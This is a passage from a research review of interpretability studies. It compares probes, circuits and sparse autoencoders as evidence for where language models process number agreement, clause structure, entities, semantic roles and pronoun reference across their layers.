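Interventions can also mislead. When Solinsky and Pakhomov increased the activation of feature 961, in the MLP of layer 4, at the end of "The dogs that the woman sees" and similar prompts, it strongly promoted plural verbs. In unedited text, however, its activation depended on the number of the noun inside the clause ("woman"), so Pythia does not use it for agreement with "dogs". If they had only boosted features, they would have assigned it to the wrong circuit.

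The strengths also aren't shares of the total effect. In the relative-clause prompts, the eight embedding features in the final list have singularising strengths from 0.20 to 0.64. These add up to 3.60, so the features' effects must overlap heavily. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features into several near-copies.

Removing a plural feature from a plural noun usually had more effect than adding it to a singular one. For feature 97, the strength was 0.64 for removal and 0.21 for addition. Nearly all the important noun features also responded to plurals. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. The leading embedding feature in Gemma 2 2B fits this conclusion, with strengths of 0.56 for removal and 0.26 for addition. The leading feature in Llama 3.1 8B also marks plurals, but adding it had more effect than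 removing it (0.69 against 0.46). They examined only the embeddings of these two larger models, so only the Pythia-70M results show how number information passes through the layers.

### A circuit that moves during training

Yao and colleagues studied agreement in Pythia-1B with neurons and attention heads instead of SAE features. They measured the gap $G$, the log of how much more likely the correct verb form is than the wrong one, on prompts like "The key to the cabinet". A circuit's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when its activations take their average values:

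$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G}$$

To test sufficiency, they gave the circuit its activations from the prompt with the opposite number, "The keys to the cabinet", and measured how far this moved the gap towards that prompt's value. Both measures involve changing the model, unlike the LinguaLens scores with similar names.

Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in a model with layers numbered from 0 to 15. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 process the subject, the head in layer 13 moves the subject's number to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb form. Averaging out the circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%, and the circuit's sufficiency was 83%. Both figures were similar on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, although they had built the circuit using only prepositional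 phrases. A single direction in the head's output had as much effect as the whole head.

The neurons at the subject fire strongly on plural nouns, but no more on singular nouns than on words that aren't nouns. This result, obtained without a sparse dictionary, matches the default singular that Solinsky and Pakhomov describe. However, both studies used Pythia models, which limits how independent they are.

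The circuit is only part of the mechanism. A second head, in layer 15, also carries some of the number information. Yao and colleagues selected and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and they left out the layer 0 MLP because averaging it disrupted the entire model. The results for Pythia-70M suggest that this MLP may be where Pythia-1B first forms the number feature.

They also repeated their measurements at different points in training. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the agreement pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000, and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of the number information from the subject to the verb, but by step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M showed similar changes, and no run had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end. The layer in which number moves from the subject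 to the verb can therefore vary even when the task and architecture stay the same. De Vries and colleagues also found probing peaks at different layers in their two BERT models.

### Control verbs and the gap between reading and use

Models seldom fail at agreement. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a harder task, identifying the understood subject of an infinitive. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does, so picking the nearest noun works only for "told". The researchers wrote 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and tested seven models in three ways. They asked the model who leaves, applied its output matrix to its intermediate activations, and trained linear probes. The table shows the percentage correct for each method, at the best layer for the last two.

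| Model | Answers | Output matrix | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who leaves but often fail to use this information. Part of the ordering comes from the method, because the probe score is the best over all layers and several combinations of tokens, while the score from questions is a fixed average of two formats. This favours the probe, especially with so few sentences.

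The probes may also have learned only to recognise particular verbs, such as "promised", since the verb determines the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this by holding out each verb in turn. On sentences of the "promised" type, the accuracy of the Qwen3-14B probe with its standard choice of tokens fell only from 95.8% to 94.4%. In the six smaller models, accuracy on these sentences dropped by at least 30 points at the probe's best layer, so those probes may detect little more than which verb is present.

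The 14B model answered only 58.3% of "promised" sentences correctly when it had to choose between two paraphrases. Its accuracy on these sentences averaged 94% or 96% over both orders of the answer options, depending on the format, which was slightly higher than on "told" sentences. Another way of scoring the "promised" sentences gave 50%. Lu and colleagues reject option order as an explanation of the gap, and their figures support this for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, but much less for the 14B model.

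Lu and colleagues' interventions test more directly whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with those from another sentence and see whether the answer changes. In the two base models, patching helped most at or near the probe's best layer. In the two instruction-tuned models, it helped most ten layers later, at layer 26 instead of 16 in Qwen3-0.6B and at layer 27 instead of 17 in Qwen3-14B. However, they patched only from the probe's best layer upwards, so they could not have found an earlier effect. They also pushed the activations of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the direction that the probe had learned, but this corrected none of the model's wrong answers at any strength. The direction a probe learns therefore need not be one that the model uses.

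### A band of layers or a relay

For grammatical number, the Pythia circuits fit a relay across layers much better than a single band of layers. The embedding already contains the plural, MLPs in many layers reinforce it at the noun, and near the end of the network attention moves it to the verb's position. A probe for number would probably succeed at almost any depth, as Li and Subramani's probes for inflection did in BERT and Llama. The late use of number also agrees with the late peak for parts of speech that amnesic probing found in BERT when the words were visible.

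Clause structure is a better test of the 2019 weights, which came from tasks about phrases and dependencies. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions such as these in 13 next-word models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The subject and verb of the inner clause are one dependency link apart in all three questions. A structural probe trained on dependency distances should therefore place them equally far apart, unless the activations contain further information about the clause. Compared with the first question, the distance was longer in the second and shorter in the third. This held in most layers of all 13 models, although the differences were only about 5% to 20% of the distance. Chen and Chin had predicted the pattern from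 phase theory, a part of Chomskyan syntax that divides sentences into domains that close off one after another.

The extra "to" might explain the longer distance, because these probes are very sensitive to intervening words. Chen and Chin therefore left the text unchanged and swapped only the activation of the main verb ("see", "expect" or "think") between versions. In 8 of the 13 models, the swap moved the distance between the inner subject and verb and the distance between "what" and the inner subject in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Unlike the readable contrast, this causal effect was concentrated around a few layers. Chen and Chin measured the effect with a probe on later activations, and they leave open whether the models' output depends on it.

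Information about clauses is therefore readable across much of the network, which counts against a narrow band of layers in the first sense of "encodes". It also fits poorly with the separate stage for complex syntax that LinguaLens placed in layers 3 to 8 of Llama 3.1. The network may still use this information in only a narrow band. The causal effects reported by Chen and Chin are local, and in amnesic probing with masked words, phrase boundaries mattered most in BERT's middle layers, although the erasure was crude.

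The agreement circuits can't be used to settle this, because they show how number information moves through the model but not how the model identifies the subject. That choice depends on an attention head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens it draws on. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked there for a feature marking subjects but didn't find one. When they removed query features one at a time from the main head, 11.0% of the removals weakened the connection between noun and verb by more than half. Removing random directions did so in 11.6% of cases.

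## Entities, semantic roles and coreference

The upper half of the pipeline has the least support. Tenney and colleagues left the position of entities unclear, and their most semantic tasks drew on nearly every layer of BERT. Dictionary studies usually address entities, roles and coreference indirectly, by testing a related property such as whether a model recognises a person's name.

### Familiar names and types of name

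Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to study why language models invent facts about people and things they know nothing about. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every feature at every layer, they then compared how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names:

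$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that fires on 80% of the known names and 10% of the unknown ones would score 0.7. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for any kind of name, so they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four types.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were also in the middle layers. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Neither simply tracks how predictable a word is, since the correlation between feature strength and the word's probability was below 0.07.

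The chat version of Gemma 2 2B sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown names. When the researchers boosted the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of 100 such questions. When they removed the feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, it declined far fewer. Boosting the feature also made attention heads in later layers attend less to the name. Those heads normally carry facts to the end of the prompt, such as "basketball" for the player Kawhi Leonard. The effects on refusals were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and boosting the known-name feature did not reduce refusals in Llama. Still, these experiments give better evidence that a model uses a feature than most dictionary studies do.

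But recognising a name is a different task from assigning it a type. A named-entity tagger should label both "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" as song titles, even though only the first is well known. A known-name feature would presumably fire on "Toronto" whether the word meant the city or the sports team, so it could not show the correction that Tenney and colleagues saw in BERT. Because Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that work across all four types, they in effect filtered out any that mark a single type.

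They do infer that early layers have more specialised features and middle layers more general ones. If the specialised features marked types, then typing would come before recognition. But their evidence is that the lowest score across types is poor in the early layers, and a feature can score badly on that measure without being specialised. Their example prompts also tend to reveal the type, as in "the movie 12 Angry Men", so a feature for films might be responding only to the word "movie".

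The study therefore doesn't place entity typing in the order, and neither does *LinguaLens*. Researchers could test this directly with the same names by dropping the type word and looking in each layer for features that separate songs from cities. Unknown names would be the most informative, because the model would have to work out their type from context or the form of the name.

### Subjects, objects and roles

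A word has a semantic role only within a particular sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test a proposal for how models store such pairings. They call the word a filler and its place in the sentence a role, although their roles are the grammatical ones of subject, verb and object. Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. The activation for "the actor will see the chef" is then approximately

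$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\left(f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{obj}}\right) + b$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, $\text{vec}$ writes the resulting grid as a single list, and training fits $W$, $b$ and the vectors. To find the subject, one multiplies the grid by a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_{\text{subj}}$ and 0 with the other two role vectors, which leaves only $f_{\text{actor}}$.

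Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to sentences with this one structure, using 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. It explained over 60% in three next-word models, for which they used the final layer's vector for the full stop.

They also trained SAEs on these vectors and checked the features against a list of concepts. Each concept pairs a position with a word, such as subject–actor. The score is the probability that a feature is stronger on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

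| Model | Ordinary SAE | SAE trained with labels | SAE built from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

Only the ordinary SAEs were trained without labels, so the results in the other two columns are closer to probing results. The ordinary SAEs matched the concepts well in the models that predict the next word, and much less well in ModernBERT, the model most like BERT.

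These results can't show at which layer semantic roles appear, for two reasons. First, each SAE covers only one final vector per model, so layers can't be compared. Second, every sentence in the SAE tests is active and has the same word order, so the subject is always the actor and always the second word. A subject–actor feature could therefore be responding to meaning, grammar or position.

Zhang and McCoy compare layers in a separate patching experiment without SAEs. The models completed "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", while the researchers replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about a linguist. The answer changed when the replaced activation was at the subject in early layers or at the end of the prompt in late layers. This traces how information about the noun moves through the network, much as the agreement circuits trace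 number. The passive sentence involves semantic roles, but a model could also complete it by choosing the occupation that the prompt has not repeated.

If the formula is right, the model would store "subject" as one vector that combines with any noun, while an SAE would split it into subject–actor, subject–chef and so on. A search for a single agent feature could then fail even if the model represents agents well.

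In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) separate semantic roles from grammar more carefully, though without using a sparse dictionary. They compared 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with their passives, which keep the roles, and with versions such as "The author saved the lawyer", which swap them. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, overall similarity between sentence vectors followed syntax instead of roles, unlike human similarity judgements. This is roughly what one would expect if the vectors tie nouns to grammatical positions, as in Zhang and McCoy's formula. Some attention heads captured roles regardless of syntax, so the models can extract them.

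Denning and colleagues also criticise the use of natural text to obtain the 2019 results on semantic roles. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", common sense is enough to identify the kicker. If many sentences in the 2019 data were like this, the layer where a probe succeeds may simply be the layer where it can recognise the nouns and the verb.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) provides the closest evidence for a comparison across layers. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small next-word models on Wikipedia and tested whether the models' activations could be used to answer questions like "Who took a walk?" With the transformer layers frozen, F1 was between 36 and 45, compared with 24 to 26 for layers with random weights. Activations for different roles formed more distinct clusters in deeper layers. This is consistent with semantic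 roles coming late in the pipeline, but the largest model had only eight layers, and the study did not test the other pipeline stages.

None of this work uses a dictionary to find the layer at which roles become readable. The sentences that Denning and colleagues wrote would suit such a test.

### One pronoun at two layers

A literature search in December 2026 found only one SAE experiment on resolving pronouns, a small part of *LinguaLens*. Jing and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that referred to an apple. The pronoun activated the features for "apple" at layer 15 but not at layer 6. Jing and colleagues conclude that Llama resolves the ambiguity as it processes the sentence through deeper layers.

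This doesn't conflict with the same paper's finding that anaphors are detected in layers 0 to 2, since detecting a pronoun is a different task from resolving it. The same feature can detect "it" in every sentence, but the referent changes between sentences, so there may be no general coreference feature. Researchers can instead use a dictionary to check whether the referent's features appear on the pronoun, as Jing and colleagues did.

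Jing and colleagues' evidence is very thin, however. They show one sentence and two of the 32 layers, so the change could have happened anywhere from layer 7 to layer 15. A different "apple" feature at layer 6 might also have given a different result. One sentence also can't rule out that Llama links the pronoun to whichever noun is most prominent. A better test would keep the pronoun and both nouns but change the context so that the pronoun refers to the other noun. They also did not remove the "apple" features to see whether Llama misunderstood the sentence.

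A similar test used a metaphor that mentions fire and describes the sun without naming it. The feature for "fire" was active at layer 6 and weaker at layer 15, where the feature for "sun" had become active. The "sun" feature can't be responding to the word itself, but Llama is trained to predict upcoming words, and the context may simply make "sun" likely. With one sentence and no intervention, it is hard to tell whether the model is predicting a likely word or understanding the metaphor.

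### Pronouns without dictionaries

Causal studies of attention give a fuller account of pronouns. *Mind the GAP* (2018) had already found signs of coreference in particular attention heads in the deep layers of transformers, though the heads differed between models. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer next-word model, continues "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Both "her" and "them" are possible, but "them" becomes unlikely if "her bike" replaces "her sister". Dang and colleagues swapped activations between 300 prompts of each kind and measured the change in the probability of "them".

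Three sets of attention heads stood out. One head in layer 13 links the pronouns already in the prompt to their referents, "her" to "Mary" and "he" to "John". The strongest of the heads that identify a group of people, such as Mary and her sister, is in layer 17. Two heads in layer 23 then attend to the people the next pronoun should refer to, and layer 23 is the only layer whose attention directly affects the choice of pronoun.

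Layer 13 of 28 is at about the same relative depth as layer 15 of 32, where Jing and colleagues saw the apple features, but they looked at too few layers for the match to mean much. Dang and colleagues also inferred the role of the layer-13 head largely from its attention pattern, and they describe that role as a hypothesis. In their task the model has to choose a new pronoun, and linking the earlier pronouns is only a first step.

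Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied BERT-type models in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, so their results are easier to compare with the 2019 claim. They used pairs of sentences in which the last word determines who "he" is, such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". They masked the pronoun, swapped activations between the two versions at one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference between Paul and George shifted.

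In the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, swapping the last word's activation had a strong effect in the early layers, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the masked pronoun first mattered at layer 6, and swaps at the two names at layer 9. The names still mattered more than the pronoun at layer 11. But when grammar gave the answer, as in "They tried to call George but [mask] weren't", the masked pronoun mattered most from layer 7 onwards, and other words had much less effect. The model therefore resolves pronouns differently depending on the clue, and a single average layer for coreference would hide this.

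ALBERT also reuses the same attention weights in every layer, so all its layers apply the same operations. At least in this model, the order of steps therefore reflects how much the model has moved and combined information by each layer, rather than some layers specialising in grammar and others in reference.

BERT rarely resolved pronouns that depend on world knowledge. Yamakoshi and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right person in both versions. The 12-layer BERT managed this for 11% of pairs, the 24-layer BERT for 15.5% and the largest ALBERT for 31.5%, compared with 94.1% for people. With grammatical clues alone, both sizes of BERT scored 81.5%. The high coreference scores in the edge-probing paper therefore probably come mostly from easier cases, and the expected layer for coreference may be weak evidence of where a model resolves the harder pronouns.

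Dictionaries have thus provided one illustration of coreference but haven't tested its place in the order. A test could use sentence pairs like these with an SAE at every layer, but it would have to account for Llama processing text from left to right. In the sentence about Paul and George, the deciding word comes after the pronoun, so Llama's vector for "he" can't reflect it at any layer. The context would have to establish the referent before the pronoun appears, or researchers would have to look for the referent's features on a later token.

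## How far a dictionary can check a probe

Probes and dictionaries agree most about single words, whose part of speech and inflection both methods can detect from the early layers onwards. This agreement is independent confirmation only if the two methods could easily have disagreed. They would be unlikely to disagree if both relied on the same flawed labels, or if a dictionary would show word features in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. When the methods do disagree, the result is just as hard to interpret, because a dictionary can miss information that the layer holds.

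### Choosing features by label

Training an SAE requires no labels, but finding the feature for the passive usually requires them. Jing and colleagues scored every feature on sentences with and without each phenomenon, and Bondielli and colleagues fitted a classifier for each part-of-speech tag. Each feature already works as a linear probe, so picking the one that best matches a label means using labelled data to choose among many probes that were learned without labels. That choice can still reflect any quirk of the labelled sentences.

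Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, treated this procedure as a probing method and compared it with ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. For each text they took the activation of the last token in Gemma 2 9B, mainly at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They then measured how much each feature's average strength differed between the two classes:

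$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x) \right|$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with the answers yes and no. The researchers kept the features with the largest differences between the two sets, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. They compared it with five methods that used the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

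Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, so guessing gives 0.5. To avoid choosing methods with hindsight, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and then recorded its score on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help on average when training data was scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

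On eight tasks with altered test texts, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The study found that classifiers trained on raw activations often do better than those trained on the dictionary's features, as Bondielli and colleagues also found for parts of speech in Llama. This is a reason not to dismiss a successful probe because the dictionary lacks a matching feature, though the study doesn't compare layers for the pipeline stages.

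Agreement between a probe and a dictionary feature can also mislead, because both may rely on the same flaw in the dataset. In distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, one dictionary feature reached an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts ended more often in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. A probe and a dictionary feature for the passive could agree in the same way if both detected the word "by".

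In another of their tasks, they found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It often fired on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical in the dataset. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The logistic regression was trained on the faulty labels, whereas the researchers used them only to select the feature. Disagreement between a feature and a label can therefore help reveal a wrong label, provided someone then checks the sentence.

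### A bias towards simple cues

Sparse training may also favour some properties over others. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that earlier methods would have labelled "reasoning" features because they activate more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. A language model then wrote counterexamples for the remaining features, and no feature passed every test.

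Their explanation involves a simplified model. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction $v_1$, and the rest of the behaviour varies over many other directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $g$ is random and spreads its length evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to $v_1$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ on the strengths, the best sparse code shrinks each component of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

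With $a = b = 1$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue has strength 1. The penalty reduces this to 0.8, which leaves 64% of the cue's squared length. The other part has the same total size, but each of its 100 components is typically only about 0.1. The penalty removes all but the few that exceed 0.2, which leaves only about 1% of that part's squared length.

Ma and colleagues didn't test linguistic categories, and a real SAE can learn directions that suit the data better. If their argument carries over, it matters most for the later pipeline stages. An agent can be almost any noun in many kinds of sentence, while a reflexive pronoun is one of only a few words. A dictionary would then tend to represent roles poorly and pronouns well at every layer, regardless of how the model uses them.

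### Dictionaries trained on random networks

For probes, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks estimate how much a classifier can learn by itself, and Voita and Titov used an ELMo with random weights as a further check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs at layers throughout Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

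For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described what activated the feature, then used that description to judge whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens in other passages. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the negative control scored close to chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models.

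The features themselves were less alike. In the random networks, typical examples fired on "papers", "trainers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads evenly over eight words has 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones.

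A clear feature for a single noun in an early layer is not evidence that the layer learned anything in training, since a layer with random weights preserves enough of the embedding to produce one. But Yun and colleagues described features in BERT becoming broader with depth, and that change does seem to depend on training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) describes a related change during training, in which some features tied to one token become features for a broader concept.

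Entropy does not indicate a feature's linguistic level, however. A feature for nouns and a feature for texts about football would both score high. The features in the negative control, which responded to many tokens for no describable reason, also scored high.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even sharpens, so an SAE may be describing that structure correctly. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models. They also cite earlier studies in which trained and random models were easier to tell apart, one on single-layer transformers and one on models of chess games. They explain the chess result by arguing that useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas most words are. The dispute is about average scores, and it leaves open whether a particular feature is learned. Researchers could test that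 by searching for the same linguistic phenomenon in dictionaries for a random copy of the model. The random features in *LinguaLens* and the random tags of Bondielli and colleagues don't test this, because both studies used only the trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, they froze the encoder's directions at random values, so training could set only each feature's threshold and output direction. They used labels to pick the best single feature for tasks such as identifying a profession or a news topic. That feature was right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for a normal SAE and 50% for guessing. Choosing from 73,728 random directions therefore achieved three quarters of the normal SAE's improvement over guessing.

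The larger the dictionary, the more features will match a construction by chance. If a dictionary had 262,144 features, as in *LinguaLens*, and each fired at random on half of all sentences, some would appear to detect the passive. With 50 passive and 50 active sentences, about three features would fire on at least 35 of the passives and at most 15 of the actives. Real features fire much less often, so chance matches are a smaller problem than in this example, but they are still a good reason to score the chosen feature on new sentences.

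Some of the other comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues are less damaging than they look. One version, whose output directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for a normal SAE. But a direction under that constraint can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. When the output directions were completely frozen, scores for editing facts in the model fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

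Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. So a real model could represent a rare construction that its dictionary misses.

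### Single words and local patterns

If many features stand for single words, their effects at different depths provide a simple test of what "early" and "late" mean. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features in six next-word models for those that respond to one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these were in the lowest layer. In the Gemma models, they were spread over roughly the first five layers.

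Cho and colleagues then subtracted the contribution of each such feature from the activation, one feature at a time, and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE type and layer, this reduced the likelihood more than removing comparable features did. The effect grew with depth. With Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the word's score before conversion to a probability fell by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter.

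Cho and colleagues report that removing early features disrupted later layers the most, causing 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as removing late features. If that total adds up the effects on every later layer, much of the difference may arise because early features have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter has about eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

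The experiment measures how strongly the model favors the word as its next output. A late feature for "dog" may therefore represent the next word instead of the current one. Part-of-speech features at layer 30 have the same ambiguity. The results support the view that the role of features changes with depth, but they don't show that the model relies more on the current word in late layers. Someone who compared only the size of the effect could easily draw that conclusion about both words and parts of speech.

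The size of the effect also depended on the SAE. On two Gemma models, Cho and colleagues matched 627 words across two types of SAE and found that removing the features affected later layers differently. The contrast was larger with a third type, in which the word almost always recovered its rank after the removal, but most of that evidence came from other language models. When two dictionary studies differ on where a feature matters, the difference may therefore come from their SAEs rather than from the model.

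Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs favour local patterns because they treat every token as a separate example. Their alternative reserves 20% of the features for information that changes slowly. An extra loss term rewards those features for having similar strengths on neighbouring tokens and different strengths on tokens from other texts.

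The tests covered layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using exam questions from many subjects. Probes on the new features identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better than probes on ordinary SAE features. Accuracy on parts of speech hardly changed. The same layer can therefore look mainly syntactic through one dictionary and much more semantic through another. If a survey assigns a layer to syntax because of its most prominent features, that result partly reflects how the SAE was trained.

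"Semantic" here refers to the topic of a text, which has little to do with the semantic tasks in the 2019 probing studies. In "Mary pushed John", the semantic role changes from one noun to the next while the topic stays the same. Rewarding smoothness would therefore not particularly favor dictionary features that pick out roles.

### Following a feature from layer to layer

To claim that a feature first appears at layer 5, one has to show that layer 4 lacks it. This is difficult with separately trained dictionaries, because they may divide up the same information differently. That can happen even within a single layer, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) states.

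In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) matched features by when they fire. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated the strengths of all features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, one feature for panic persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, but more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

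Some new features looked like combinations of old ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia fired almost only when two layer 1 features did, one for the Baltic region and one for place names. Other new features were more specialised than earlier ones. A layer 2 feature fired on the word "evidence" in several contexts, while a related layer 4 feature fired mainly on evidence in court. Both patterns fit a gradual build-up from words to contexts, but these are selected examples, and the correlation between two features only weakly predicted whether removing one would change the other.

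The turnover rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Cho and colleagues used the same public set of GPT-2 dictionaries but compared the features' directions, and counted a cosine similarity of only 0.3 as a match. They found no match for 86.8% of features between layers 0 and 1, but for only 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites another matching study, *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), for the finding that most features stay relatively unchanged. The 2024 study's method pairs each feature in one layer with exactly one in another, and the quality of the pairs varies with how many features are active at once.

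These figures cannot be used to determine how much turnover comes from the model without knowing how many features fail to match between two SAEs trained separately on the same layer. Balcells and colleagues checked whether vanished features remained in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suspect that the features had split or merged.

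Comparing only the automatic descriptions of a feature can also make it seem to change more between layers than it does. The descriptions of the panic feature include "a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4 and "the concept of panic" at layer 5, although the two versions correlate at 0.98.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided the matching problem by training one SAE on the activations from all layers, much as Yun and colleagues had done for BERT with sparse coding. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward. To test this, they calculated how the strength of feature $j$ on token $t$ is distributed over the layers:

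$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

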